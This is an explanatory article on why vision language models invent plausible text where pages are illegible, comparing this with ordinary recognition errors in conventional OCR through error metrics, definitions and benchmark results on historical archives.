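# Hallucinated text in vision language models when the input is illegible, and how it differs from ordinary recognition error

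## What text recognition does and what counts as hallucinated text

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of text into machine-readable text. For handwriting, the task is also called handwritten text recognition. By the 1950s, dedicated machines could match printed characters against stored templates, according to the survey *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Later software found the lines of text on a page and recognised their characters with a component built only for that task. This approach is conventional OCR, and it is still widely used.

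Vision language models (VLMs) have recently taken over much of the work of text recognition. A VLM takes images and text as input and writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *olmOCR 2* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025) describes end-to-end transcription by such models as rare before 2025 and widespread since. VLMs often read better than the software they replace, but where part of a page is illegible, they sometimes write fluent text that nothing on the page supports. "Illegible" here means that nobody can recover the characters from the image, even if a reader could work them out from the surrounding words.

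### How conventional OCR reads a line

Conventional OCR begins by finding the lines of text. *An Overview of the Tesseract OCR Engine* (Smith, 2007) lists line finding among the novel or unusual parts of Tesseract, an open-source engine still used as a standard point of comparison. Early versions of Tesseract then looked for the best way to cut each word into characters and classified the pieces. Since version 4.00, Tesseract has also had a neural network that recognises a whole line at once.

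*An End-to-End Trainable Neural Network for Image-based Sequence Recognition* (Shi, Bai and Yao, 2015) describes a line recogniser of this type. The program scales the image to a fixed height, and one network turns it into a left-to-right row of feature vectors, or frames, each describing a narrow strip of the image. A second network gives every frame a probability for each character of the alphabet and for an extra label, "blank", which stands for no character. Decoding takes the most likely label in each frame, merges neighbouring repeats and then deletes the blanks. For example, `--hh-e-l-ll-oo--`, where a hyphen stands for a blank, becomes "hello"; the blank between the l's keeps them from being merged into one. This method is called connectionist temporal classification (CTC). The probability of "hello" is the sum of the probabilities of all the label sequences that reduce to it, so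 choosing the best label frame by frame only approximates the most likely string.

Such a recogniser cannot output more letters than the image has frames, and each letter corresponds to a particular stretch of the line. Where a blot covers the ink, no character scores well in those frames, so the output will probably have a few wrong letters or a gap.

Language plays some part in this. The second network in Shi and colleagues' design looks at neighbouring frames in both directions, which helps it tell an "i" from an "l". Their program can also restrict its output to a lexicon by choosing the most likely entry within a set number of edits of the raw reading. *Adapting the Tesseract Open Source OCR Engine for Multilingual OCR* (Smith, Antonova and Lee, 2009) also mentions a module for linguistic post-processing. Conventional OCR with a dictionary can therefore turn a smudge into a real word,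 but it cannot go on to generate the rest of the sentence.

### How a vision language model reads it

In a VLM, a vision encoder cuts the image into patches and converts them into vectors. A further component, the projector, maps these into the space in which a language model represents words. The language model then writes the transcription. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image vectors, the instruction and everything it has written so far. It picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step until it produces a token that means "stop". With the instruction left out for brevity, the probability of a whole transcription is a product:

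p(text | image) = p(t₁ | image) × p(t₂ | image, t₁) × p(t₃ | image, t₁, t₂) × …

If the image vectors carry almost no information about the third word, the factor p(t₃ | image, t₁, t₂) is close to p(t₃ | t₁, t₂), which is what a language model computes with no image. After "Paid to John", that distribution favours common surnames. This is the language prior, the probabilities a model assigns to text before it takes the image into account. Because the prior doesn't depend on the image, the next word fits the grammar and the period style whether or not there was anything to read. That word then becomes part of the context for everything after it, so an invented surname on the first line makes the same surname more likely on the fifth.

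The model's probabilities over the vocabulary also add up to one whatever the image contains, so the arithmetic doesn't make it stop when text is illegible. Abstention, which means declining to give a reading, for instance by writing "[illegible]", is one possible continuation, and the model produces it only if training has made it likely in such places.

Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, put a number on the image's share in each token. They run the model a second time with the image removed and the earlier output held fixed, and compare:

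gain(t) = log p(t | image, prompt) − log p(t | prompt)

A gain of zero means the token was equally probable with and without the page. A wrong word with a gain near zero came from the language prior, while one with a high gain came from misreading the image.

Even without a blot, a word that any person could read may reach the language model with little usable information. According to Li and colleagues, encoders designed for photographs worked at 224 to 384 pixels and could miss small characters altogether. *Detached Skip-Links and R-Probe* (2026) distinguishes the loss of fine detail in the encoder from a different fault, in which the detail survives but the projector delivers it in a form that the language model uses poorly.

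The clearest example of hallucinated text comes from pages with no text on them. Poznanski and colleagues found that a bug in their data loader had skipped every blank page during training of their model, olmOCR, and that the trained model hallucinated text when given a blank page. They fixed the bug and retrained the model, but its overall score on their benchmark stayed at 78.5, so the benchmark did not detect the problem.

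A VLM can also return no text. *GlotOCR Bench* (2026) covers many writing systems, most of which current models read badly. On average across those scripts, dots.ocr returned nothing 42.1% of the time. Hunyuan-OCR always returned some text, and 68.2% of the time it wrote in a different, recognisable script. Both models are VLMs. Their architecture allows fluent output without evidence, but how often this happens depends a good deal on the particular model, and presumably on its training.

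### Character and word error rates

The usual measure of a transcription is the character error rate (CER). A program aligns the output with the correct text and counts the fewest edits that would turn one into the other:

CER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted characters, D the number missing from the output, I the number added, and N the length of the correct text. The word error rate (WER) uses the same formula with words in place of characters.

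In this example, the true text of a ledger entry is "Paid to John Harker 40 pounds", which has six words and 29 characters, including spaces. One copy of the ledger is fully legible, but the software misreads "John" as "Jolm". In another copy, a blot covers the whole surname, and the correct text is known only from the clean copy. The table gives the scores for that misreading and for three ways a system might handle the blot.

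| Output | Edits | CER | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to Jolm Harker 40 pounds | 2 | 6.9% | 16.7% |
| Paid to John Parker 40 pounds | 1 | 3.4% | 16.7% |
| Paid to John 40 pounds | 7 | 24.1% | 16.7% |
| Paid to John [illegible] 40 pounds | 10 | 34.5% | 16.7% |

"Jolm" is an obvious slip, and most readers would correct it without looking at the page. "Parker" names another man, and nothing about it looks wrong. Yet "Parker" has the lowest CER of the four outputs, while the honest "[illegible]" has the highest, ten times that of "Parker", unless the scorer makes an exception for the marker. All four outputs have the same WER.

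How a study averages these rates also matters. CER has no upper limit, because a system can add any number of characters. Karamolegkou and colleagues report 49 lines of printed Arabic on which LightOnOCR-1B got stuck repeating text. The mean CER on those lines was 6,894%, which raised the model's mean over the whole test from 234% to 335%. A few such failures can greatly raise the mean while barely changing the median. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) gives both for 17 OCR systems on 175 microfilmed pages from the Uruguayan dictatorship. Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode had the lowest median CER, at 1.72%, but its mean was 11.17%.

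Some researchers also sort errors by type. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2026) uses a lexicon of eighteenth-century English to separate real-word errors from non-word errors. This method would class "Parker" as a real-word error, if the lexicon includes the surname, and "Jolm" as a non-word error. But it sorts errors by their form, and an ordinary misreading can also produce a real word.

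### A working definition

Gardella and colleagues argue that "hallucination" has no settled meaning in OCR. They call an error a hallucination if the text is linguistically plausible but "lacks direct visual evidence in the source image or actively contradicts it." A word that suits the context but appears nowhere in the image is therefore a hallucination, while reading an "e" as a "c" on a degraded scan is still a recognition error because it misreads marks that are on the page. They use this definition to argue that VLMs have a distinct type of failure that low error rates conceal.

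This definition works well for the blotted surname. There are no marks to misread, so "Parker" can only be hallucinated text, while "Jolm" is a recognition error. Legible text is harder to classify. If the surname is in plain view and the output is still "Parker", the output is plausible and contradicts the image, so it meets the definition. However, misreading a capital H would produce the same output. Choosing between the two descriptions requires knowing why the model produced the P, which the transcription does not show.

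Rules based only on the output have the opposite problem. Karamolegkou and colleagues apply a scheme to Greek that counts a change of one or two letters within the same script as a visual confusion, and only a larger change as a word substitution. By that rule, "Parker" for "Harker" is a visual confusion even when no letters were legible in the image.

Other researchers define hallucination much more broadly. *Dr.V* (2025), a study of errors about video, includes an example of an "OCR hallucination" in its instructions for building test questions, in which a model reports a price of $148.88 as $149.98. Gardella and colleagues would call those two misread digits an ordinary recognition error. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026), on a shared task in which teams competed to detect hallucinations, has separate categories for invention and for errors caused by misreading text, but counts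 both as hallucination. Hallucination rates from different papers are therefore rarely comparable.

### Four borderline cases

Spelling correction is a frequent issue with old documents. Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode corrected the misspelling "avejas" on one of the Uruguayan pages but left another, "permamentes", unchanged. The corrected word is plausible but contradicts the image, so the definition covers it, although Gardella and colleagues discuss it separately as orthographic normalisation. *Detached Skip-Links and R-Probe* calls reading "appie" as "apple" a hallucination. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) altered about 5% of the characters in 1,455 documents before rendering them as images and treated the altered text as correct, so a model loses marks for restoring the usual word.

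This is better called rewriting, because the model replaces what is printed with a more common word or spelling. It differs from the blot case because the marks were legible, even if the same language prior is at work in both. Some users want such normalisation, and the survey by Li and colleagues allows it when it follows a declared output convention. Rewriting "avejas" was a problem because nobody had declared one, and the models had been instructed to preserve the spelling.

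Omissions fall outside the definition, which covers only text that a model wrote without evidence. The SHROOM-Visions task could not record them, because its participants mark spans within the model's response. Omissions are still transcription failures, since Li and colleagues define OCR as faithful transcription, which must be complete as well as verifiable. They can also mislead readers much as invented text does. If a model drops the surname from an entry and writes "Paid to John 40 pounds", a historian would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

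Repetition loops, in which a model writes the same few tokens over and over, have no visual evidence behind them, but they are also implausible, so they fail the last condition. Gardella and colleagues classify them as incomplete transcription and observe that they often begin at long rows of dots. Karamolegkou and colleagues classify them as overgeneration, together with other words that are not on the page. In the latter study, VLMs produced loops on 1.1% of olmOCR-2-7B's Greek pages and on 0.1% to 1.5% of Arabic lines, depending on the model, while the conventional engines Tesseract and Kraken produced none. It seems right to exclude loops from hallucinated text because, although both arise from open-ended generation, readers notice loops at once and programs can detect them. For example, olmOCR 2 checks whether the model has failed to produce its stop token and, if so, tries again with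 more randomness in the choice of tokens.

The remaining case is the lucky guess. The blot covers the surname, the model writes "Harker", and the clean copy shows that this is right, so the CER is zero. Gardella and colleagues define a hallucination as a type of error, so their definition, as worded, excludes this guess. Yet the guess has no more direct visual evidence to support it than "Parker" had.

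Authors disagree about this, mostly without arguing the point. Li and colleagues are the strictest. They require every element of the output to be verifiable from visual evidence in the image, which rules out "Harker" even if it is correct. The annotation guidelines in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) define hallucination as text that the image does not support, but tell annotators to mark only the characters that would have to change to make the answer correct. A lucky guess therefore meets the definition but goes unmarked. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025), a benchmark on blurred and damaged documents, includes contextual coherence alongside edge sharpness and contrast in the checks a model should make on each character, so it treats context as part of the grounds for a reading. Karamolegkou and colleagues, despite their warnings, accept that linguistic expectations can improve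 recognition when they complement the visual evidence.

Some of this disagreement comes from treating all context alike. If a blot hides only the "n" in "pounds", the other five letters and the sum before them leave one sensible reading, and hardly anyone would object to a transcriber supplying it. If a blot hides the surname after "Paid to John", thousands of names are possible. A model that correctly writes "Harker" there is right by luck, and it will probably write a wrong name just as fluently at the next blotted entry. Someone who has only the transcription can't tell the lucky guess from the wrong one, which is a good reason to judge a reading by the evidence for it as well as by whether it is correct. But the strict view also rules out supplying the "n" in "pounds". Uncertainty tags are one attempt to avoid this problem. The model puts them around the parts of its own transcription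 that it rates as unreliable.

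## The view that hallucinated text is a different kind of error

Gardella and colleagues make the fullest case that VLMs have brought a new kind of error into text recognition. Their case depends on the cause of the error. When software reads "John" as "Jolm", the marks on the page explain the mistake, because the stem of the h looks like an l and its arch joins the n to look like an m. A sharper scan would probably prevent the mistake. When a VLM writes "Parker" where a blot covers the surname, nothing in the blot explains the P, or why the name is "Parker" rather than "Potter", and a blot of another shape would probably have produced the same name.

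The difference matters for correction. *Improving OCR using internal document redundancy* (Belzarena, Mowlavi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to correct OCR output from typewritten and printed pages. The program cuts out the image of each character, groups the images by shape and looks at how the OCR engine labelled each group. If a large enough majority of a group has the label "h", the program changes the other labels to "h". This works because each character in the output belongs to a patch of ink that the program can compare with other patches. The program can't check an invented surname this way, because the surname has no patch of its own.

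Hallucinated text also has no visible signs of error in the transcription. Gardella and colleagues point out that most research on the effects of OCR errors and how to correct them deals with the errors of conventional systems, such as substituted characters and wrongly split words. Correction can work if the errors stay within certain bounds and follow predictable patterns. A wrong name that reads naturally contains very little that a correction program could detect.

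This view depends only on the claim that no mark at the blotted spot determined which name the model wrote. Saying that the page did not cause the error goes too far, because the blot removed the evidence and the words "Paid to John", which the model read correctly, narrowed the choice to surnames.

### The Uruguayan microfilm pages

The main evidence comes from the Berrutti archive, a collection of microfilmed documents from the dictatorship that ruled Uruguay between 1973 and 1985. Azucena Berrutti, the minister of defence, discovered the films in 2006. They hold over 3 million pages, most of them typewritten. The public test set contains 175 pages, chosen to represent the archive without exposing sensitive personal information. The scans are pure black and white, so a faint stroke either comes out black or disappears.

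Belzarena and colleagues, who published the test set, rated 74 pages as high quality, 55 as medium and 46 as low, based on how hard they looked to transcribe. Human experts produced the reference text by correcting Tesseract's output. Any errors they missed would favour Tesseract, so this procedure cannot explain why most VLMs scored better than Tesseract.

Gardella and colleagues ran 17 systems on these pages: four conventional engines, ten VLMs built for OCR and three general-purpose VLMs. There are 18 sets of results because they tested one general-purpose model, Qwen 3.6, with and without its reasoning mode. In that mode, the model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Because of the archive's privacy requirements, they used only models that run locally, so they did not test the leading commercial ones.

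All models that accept free-form instructions received the same prompt, with instructions to keep the original spelling, accents and abbreviations. It ended with "Do not invent missing text. Use [ilegible] only for unreadable text." Systems with a fixed OCR prompt did not receive these instructions.

### Median and mean error rates

The table gives nine of the 18 sets of results. Its last column comes from a follow-up by the same group, *Entity-Aware Evaluation of OCR Systems for Historical Document Transcription* (Mariño, Belzarena and colleagues, 2026), which divided the total number of errors in the collection by the total number of characters, so long pages count for more.

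| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER | Mean WER | CER, all pages pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning mode | General VLM | 1.72% | 11.17% | 15.12% | 14.08% |
| Qwen 3.6 | General VLM | 2.01% | 9.19% | 18.58% | 9.78% |
| Gemma 4 | General VLM | 3.27% | 10.06% | 24.29% | 12.99% |
| Surya-OCR | OCR VLM | 4.00% | 8.87% | 19.13% | 8.15% |
| Qianfan-OCR | OCR VLM | 4.45% | 23.75% | 37.69% | 24.84% |
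| DocTR | Conventional | 5.74% | 10.23% | 31.43% | 10.82% |
| PP-OCRv5 | Conventional | 8.18% | 10.87% | 27.33% | 10.73% |
| Tesseract | Conventional | 11.86% | 20.92% | 41.21% | 20.34% |
| EasyOCR | Conventional | 20.70% | 25.41% | 59.47% | 28.79% |

On the median page, Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode makes fewer than two errors per hundred characters, while DocTR, the best of the conventional engines, makes almost six. On the mean, DocTR is slightly ahead of Qwen. DocTR beats only two of the 14 sets of VLM results by the median but nine by the mean. In the pooled column, Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode drops to tenth of 18, behind DocTR and PP-OCRv5.

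Qwen 3.6's mean error rate in reasoning mode is so far above its median that some pages must have very high error rates. For instance, nine pages in ten with an error rate of 2% and a tenth with about 94% would produce that mean. Gardella and colleagues conclude that VLMs transcribe most documents very accurately and occasionally fail badly, which seems right.

But the gap is weak evidence for hallucinated text. The pages average about 2,000 characters, so replacing a six-letter surname with another of the same length adds at most 0.3 percentage points to a page's CER. When a page's error rate is above 50%, it is more likely that the output is missing much of the text, contains a repetition loop or is in the wrong order. The word error rates also suggest this. DocTR's mean WER is three times its mean CER, as expected from single wrong letters scattered over many words. For Qwen 3.6 in reasoning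 mode the ratio is only 1.4, which fits whole passages that are missing or extra.

Conventional engines have such pages too. Tesseract's mean is 9.1 points above its median, and the gap for Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode is 9.5 points. Qwen differs in how well it does on the other pages.

### Four types of failure

Gardella and colleagues compared transcriptions with the page images and describe four recurrent types of failure. In the first, which they call incomplete transcription, models skip passages at the start, middle or end of a page, or stop transcribing and fall into a loop. Ordinary scoring generally catches these failures because they raise the error rate.

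The second type, orthographic normalisation, is the rewriting in the "avejas" example. Surya-OCR did less of it than the other VLMs, but where the typing was ambiguous, it often produced an English word in a Spanish document. Gardella and colleagues suspect it has a stronger prior towards English, which could also explain why it left Spanish misspellings uncorrected. DocTR did not seem to correct spelling at all, but it sometimes misread the misspelled word, so the original spelling was still lost.

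Spurious additions are words or phrases that match no region of the page, and badly degraded patches seem to be a strong trigger. Given one such patch with no recoverable text, most of the VLMs shown wrote plausible words instead of marking it as unreadable. Different models wrote different words, which Gardella and colleagues take as a further sign that the words came from language priors and not from the image.

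The plausibility of the words is better evidence than disagreement, because random misreadings of specks and scratches would seldom produce plausible words. Disagreement alone isn't enough, since two conventional engines can also read the same smudge differently.

In an archive that human rights investigators use, VLMs reading lists of names added names that were not in the document, even where the text was clear. This probably happens easily in lists, because after ten surnames another surname is a likely continuation, and the grammar doesn't mark where the list ends.

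In the last type, semantic substitutions and insertions, the model keeps the sentence structure but changes particular words. It replaces one person's name with another's, or one country with another, usually one with a similar spelling. The sentence still makes sense because the replacement tends to belong to the same category as the original.

### Names and identifiers on the same pages

Mariño and colleagues measured part of what the earlier study had only illustrated. They marked 5,209 mentions of people, dates, places, organisations and identifiers, such as document numbers, and counted how many each system reproduced exactly. Qwen 3.6 reproduced 85.4% without reasoning but only 68.0% with it, even though its median CER was lower with reasoning. DocTR came thirteenth with 59.0%.

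When the researchers allowed up to two wrong characters per mention, DocTR rose to fourth place. Many of its errors were in accented vowels or the letter ñ, so a name it gets wrong often still identifies the right person. Some other systems still failed to recover many mentions. This fits the view that conventional OCR misreads individual letters in names, while VLMs tend to replace or drop whole names, although Surya-OCR, a VLM, also gained a good deal from the allowance.

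Identifiers are a useful test because context can seldom supply a document number. DocTR read 70.1% of them exactly, its best result for any category. GLM-OCR found 89.5% of the places but only 27.8% of the identifiers, and PaddleOCR-VL found 83.2% and 21.8%. Qwen 3.6 without reasoning was an exception among the VLMs, finding 79.2% of identifiers. Identifiers presumably contain few accents for DocTR to miss, which may explain part of its contrast with the VLMs.

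The measure also can't distinguish a replaced name from a skipped line. And it counts only correct mentions that appear in the output, so adding two nonexistent people to a list doesn't lower a model's score. Mariño and colleagues acknowledge this and leave counting invented names to future work.

### Counts from other collections

*CHURRO* (Semnani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 transcriptions of historical documents by a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 VL (3B), and found major hallucinations in 36% of them. One page was an eighteenth-century letter in Dutch. The model recognised that it was a letter but could not read it, and produced text such as "Dit is een brief" ("This is a letter"). This is close to a pure case of the error the view describes, because the model got the topic from the page's appearance and made up the words without using the handwriting.

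The same study also shows that the fault is not built into VLMs. After the researchers trained this model on their collection of historical documents, they found no hallucinations in its output. The architecture had not changed, but the model read old documents better. On handwritten pages, the average similarity of its output to the correct text rose from 42.9% to 70.1%. The Dutch letter was also not strictly illegible, since human transcribers had read it.

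*METATR* (Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant, 2026) reports hallucinations in a column separate from CER, but for only five documents. The two conventional systems, Azure Layout and PeroOCR, had none. DeepSeek-OCR and DeepSeek-OCR-2 each hallucinated on two documents, and LightOnOCR-2, GPT-5.1 and Mistral AI small on one each. The other ten VLMs also had none, so this count is weak evidence about how conventional systems and VLMs differ.

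Karamolegkou and colleagues made a larger comparison, checking how often a misread word was itself a real word. In printed Arabic, 44.5% of the misreadings by five VLMs were real words, compared with 34.3% for Tesseract and 21.9% for Kraken, a conventional engine trained on similar books. In Ancient Greek, the figures were 27.2%, 21.2% and 17.1%. As a group, then, a larger share of the VLMs' errors look like correct text, but the difference is one of degree. LightOnOCR-1B, one of the five VLMs, had a lower share in Greek (16.3%) than either conventional engine.

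In that study, VLMs also made some errors that conventional OCR systems did not. The VLMs wrote formatting code into the transcription or put stretches of Latin letters into Arabic lines. These errors are easy to see, unlike a wrong surname.

### TrOCR and Qwen on eighteenth-century print

Vesalainen and colleagues compared TrOCR, a network built only for text recognition, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose VLM. They prepared about 195,000 line images of eighteenth-century print for training and fine-tuned both models on comparable data. They then tested both on the same set of about 10,000 lines, taken from some 200 pages of English books that were not in the training set. Each model saw one line at a time, so neither could draw on the rest of the page. The correct text kept the old spelling, including the long s (ſ).

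Qwen made fewer errors than TrOCR, with a character error rate of 0.60% against 1.05% and a word error rate of 2.48% against 3.89%. Poor images also affected it less. Its character error rate rose from 0.50% on colour scans to 0.77% on black-and-white ones, while TrOCR's rose from 0.82% to 1.46%. Most errors were small, and 82.0% of Qwen's and 77.5% of TrOCR's needed only one or two character edits to correct.

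The researchers then tested four hypotheses about the kinds of error that each model would make:

- **Visual grounding.** TrOCR should make more errors that follow the shapes of the letters. The results supported this. TrOCR wrote "summened" for "summoned", for example, which is not a word but looks like what was printed.
- **Linguistic regularisation.** Qwen should turn doubtful marks into plausible words. It changed "rigorously enforced" to "merely enforced" and "Groans of the Britains" to "Gentleman of the Britains". But the overall share of real-word errors did not clearly separate the models, so the support comes from examples.
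- **Orthographic normalisation.** Qwen should modernise old spellings. It wrote "Ancient" for "Antient" and "employ" for "imploy", whereas TrOCR's changes were mostly confined to splitting joined letters, as in "Caesar" for "Cæsar". The total rates were similar once the researchers had accounted for the long s, and they call the support qualified.
- **Error propagation.** The two models should differ in how far a mistake spreads along the line. TrOCR's mistakes spread further. It turned "lords of, see Lords" into "jects of, see hards", while Qwen's errors more often stayed within a word or two.

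In the propagation results, the dedicated recogniser drifted away from the text on these lines more often than the VLM did, so drift is not simply a VLM problem.

The comparison is also not a clean test of model design. Unlike conventional OCR systems that label each strip of a line separately, TrOCR has a text decoder that writes one token after another, as a VLM does, so both models can continue from what they have already written. TrOCR made one error of the kind this view would attribute to a VLM, writing "his incapable to fulfil" for "his inequality to fulfil". Qwen is also much larger and was trained on far more varied data, so the experiment cannot show that design alone caused the differences, although Vesalainen and colleagues tend to attribute them to design.

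Showing the model one line at a time may have caused some of the substitutions. Two of the listed examples, "tarded", which became "seemed", and "ward", which became "used", look like the second halves of "retarded" and "forward", split across two lines. A model that had seen the whole page might have copied them correctly.

### Substitutions in legible text

Gardella and colleagues' qualitative error analysis gives examples of each type of failure but no rates, so a reader cannot tell whether invented names appeared on two of the 175 pages or on fifty, or which model is worst. The examples do show that current VLMs, including some that score well on CER, make these errors.

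A more serious difficulty for the view is that most of the semantic substitutions Gardella and colleagues found replaced clearly legible words, so illegibility is not the only trigger. The argument from cause is also harder to apply to these substitutions, because there was a mark on the page that should have determined the word. They attribute the substitutions to the model departing from the source as it generates text. But the wrong words usually resembled the right ones, as they would in a partial misreading. The unreadable patch and the extra names in lists are much clearer cases, since there were no words there to misread.

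Karamolegkou and colleagues calculate a median image gain of 0.17 for the tokens in the Greek test where olmOCR-2-7B had substituted a different word. If the gain is a natural logarithm, the image made those tokens only about 1.2 times as probable as they were without it. For Qwen3-VL-8B's substituted words the median was 1.97, or about seven times as probable, which was higher than for its small errors in accents and similar details (1.30). Classified by cause, many of olmOCR-2-7B's wrong words would count as hallucinated text and many of Qwen3-VL-8B's as misreadings, although both models are VLMs.

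## The view that it comes from the same use of context that improves reading

People read difficult handwriting by combining the marks on the page with what they expect the text to say. If a blot hides the "n" in "pounds", most readers supply it without noticing. On this view, a VLM that writes "Parker" where a blot covers the surname is using context in the same way, but with no legible marks to go on. The same tendency lets the model read a faded "pounds" correctly, so removing it would also make the model worse at reading faded text.

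Gardella and colleagues, who treat hallucinated text as a distinct type of failure, partly accept this view. They attribute many of the best benchmark scores to the use of context, but say it may become a liability on badly degraded pages.

### Bayes' rule and an unusual spelling

Bayes' rule describes how a reader should combine marks with expectation. The probability that a page has a certain text and also looks a certain way can be written as P(text | image) × P(image) or as P(image | text) × P(text). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(image) gives:

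P(text | image) = P(image | text) × P(text) / P(image)

P(image) is the same for every candidate reading, so it drops out when a reader compares two of them:

P(text | image) ∝ P(image | text) × P(text)

P(text) is the language prior. P(image | text) is the probability that a page with that text would look like this one, and it measures how well the marks fit the reading.

Suppose that a register contains the surname "Tayler" and that "Taylor" is 20 times as common. Before looking at the entry, a reader should give odds of 20 to 1 for "Taylor" over "Tayler". The marks on the page then multiply or divide those odds.

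| State of the name | What the marks favour | Combined odds | Likeliest reading | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | "Tayler", 1,000 to 1 | 50 to 1 for "Tayler" | Tayler | 98% |
| Blurred | "Tayler", 2 to 1 | 10 to 1 for "Taylor" | Taylor | 91% |
| Covered by a blot | Neither | 20 to 1 for "Taylor" | Taylor | 95% |

On the blurred page, the marks favour the correct spelling, but the reader still gets it wrong. Only the strength of the visual evidence differs between the three rows. The same calculation can also explain why a model rewrites legible text. If its prior favours the standard spelling of a word by 100,000 to 1 and the marks favour the misspelling by 1,000 to 1, the standard spelling is still favoured by 100 to 1.

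Using context reduces errors over many entries. Suppose a register has 2,100 blurred names, of which 2,000 are "Taylor" and 100 are "Tayler", and the marks favour the right spelling two times in three. A reader who goes by the marks alone gets 700 names wrong. A reader who uses Bayes' rule to combine the marks with how common each spelling is writes "Taylor" every time, and so gets only 100 names wrong but misreads every Tayler in the register.

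A VLM learns P(text | image) directly from images paired with their transcriptions, without working out the two factors separately. Training still encourages it to use the prior, because the usual objective rewards a model for giving the correct text a high probability, and the model does best on average when its probabilities match those of Bayes' rule. That prior reflects the training data, though, so odds of 20 to 1 would be badly wrong for a village where many people are named Tayler.

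### Language models in earlier recognisers

Text recognition used language models long before VLMs. A strict lexicon, such as the optional one in Shi and colleagues' program, is a crude prior that gives every word outside the list a probability of zero. An n-gram model is less rigid and estimates the probability of each letter or word from the few before it, so after "th" it gives "e" a higher probability than "c". Developers combined these estimates with scores for the shapes of the letters, which is close to applying Bayes' rule explicitly.

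Neural recognisers also learned vocabulary that nobody had put in by hand. In *On Vocabulary Reliance in Scene Text Recognition*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained four recognisers on the same set of about 7 million synthetic word images and tested them on photographs of words. The recognisers read 91% to 93% of the words that had appeared in training, but only 69% to 76% of those that had not. The largest drop was in Shi and colleagues' design, which labels each strip of the image and has no text decoder.

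Some of that gap may come from the test images, so Wan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They made two new training sets with the same image generator, one from real words and the other from random strings of similar lengths. They then tested each recogniser on two sets of photographs. The first set was harder, with many blurred or distorted images, and contained only words from the real-word training set. The second had clear photographs of other words. The table gives the accuracy of the basic version of each design.

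| Design | Harder images, familiar words: trained on random strings | Harder images, familiar words: trained on real words | Clear images, unfamiliar words: trained on random strings | Clear images, unfamiliar words: trained on real words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention decoder | 68.5% | 85.7% | 73.3% | 61.0% |
| CTC | 64.1% | 77.8% | 71.5% | 73.6% |
| Segmentation | 68.9% | 79.7% | 73.3% | 78.8% |

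An attention decoder writes one character after another, much as a VLM writes tokens, while a segmentation model classifies each character separately. Training on real words helped every design on the harder images, as expected under this view, but it reduced accuracy on unfamiliar words only for the attention decoder, in all three versions that Wan and colleagues tested. This somewhat supports the idea that open-ended generation adds its own risk.

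This loss of accuracy was largely avoidable, however. When half the training images showed real words and half showed random strings, the attention decoder read 81.8% of the familiar words and 80.1% of the unfamiliar ones. Its accuracy fell four points on familiar words and rose 19 points on unfamiliar ones. The *Out-of-Vocabulary Challenge Report* (2022) describes a competition devoted to reading unfamiliar words.

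### Accuracy on historical documents

The practical case for context is that the best VLMs read old documents better than conventional systems do. *CHURRO* tests this most broadly, with a dataset of 99,491 pages from 155 collections, covering 46 groups of languages and 22 centuries. The score is one minus the number of character edits divided by the length of the longer text, so a perfect transcription scores 100%.

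| System | Printed pages | Handwritten pages |
|---|---|---|
| CHURRO, a 3B VLM trained on this dataset | 82.3% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 63.6% |
| Azure OCR | 71.9% | 47.7% |

Azure OCR, a conventional pipeline, supports handwriting in only five languages. The handwritten test covers 21, so its results overstate the general advantage of VLMs. Of the 29 VLMs tested without further training, only four beat Azure on print and six on handwriting. Strong language ability is not enough for a high score, since GPT-5 scored only 60.7% on print.

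The invented Dutch letter from the same study fits the Bayesian account fairly well, although few letters begin "Dit is een brief" ("This is a letter"), so it was a poor guess even if the model knew only that the page was a letter. On this view, the hallucinations would have disappeared after training because the model made better use of the marks on the page. But the training also taught the model how old documents are worded, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better vision and how much from a better prior.

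In *Unlocking the Archives*, Humphries, Leddy and colleagues (2024) tested three general-purpose models of the time on 50 pages of English handwriting from 1761 to 1827. They chose pages that, as far as they knew, had never been online, because a model can reproduce text from its training data instead of reading the page. For comparison, they ran Transkribus, a widely used platform with recognisers built for handwriting.

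Claude Sonnet 3.5 had a word error rate of 15.9%, compared with 18.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 19.7% for the best Transkribus model and 23.0% for GPT-4o. The researchers then stopped counting changes to capitals and punctuation as errors, along with corrected spellings such as "employed" for "employ'd". Claude's rate fell to 8.9% and that of Transkribus to 13.2%. Claude's error rate had been about a fifth lower than that of Transkribus and was now about a third lower, so part of its strength lay in finding the right word while losing the original form.

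When Claude received both the page image and the Transkribus draft, the character error rate fell to 3.0%, compared with 8.0% for the draft and 7.3% for Claude's own transcription. But models barely improved their own drafts. Humphries and colleagues suggest that a model may write "furs" for the historical spelling "furrs" because "furs" is more probable, and the word looks just as probable when the same model checks it. A Transkribus error such as "furr5" looks wrong and is easy to correct. If they are right, the prior that helps a model correct another system's errors also makes it harder for the model to detect its own.

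These results may not extend to other languages. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Handwritten Text Recognition* (2025), by Crosilla, Klic and Colavizza, compared general models with Transkribus on handwriting in several languages. Levchenko's *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025) reports that the comparison had no consistent winner and that the commercial models did best in English. This would be expected if much of the advantage comes from a prior that is strongest in English.

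Levchenko also varied the amount of context, using 1,029 pages of eighteenth-century Russian print. Each model transcribed the text once line by line and once with the whole page as input. Seven of the 11 models had lower character error rates with the whole page. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 9.35% to 3.36%, but Claude 3.7's rose from 5.63% to 7.32%, and Llama-4-Scout's from 8.98% to 15.94%. A whole page also has a more complex layout and more lines to keep track of, so the test does not isolate the effect of language. The results still suggest that context can help considerably when a model can handle a full page.

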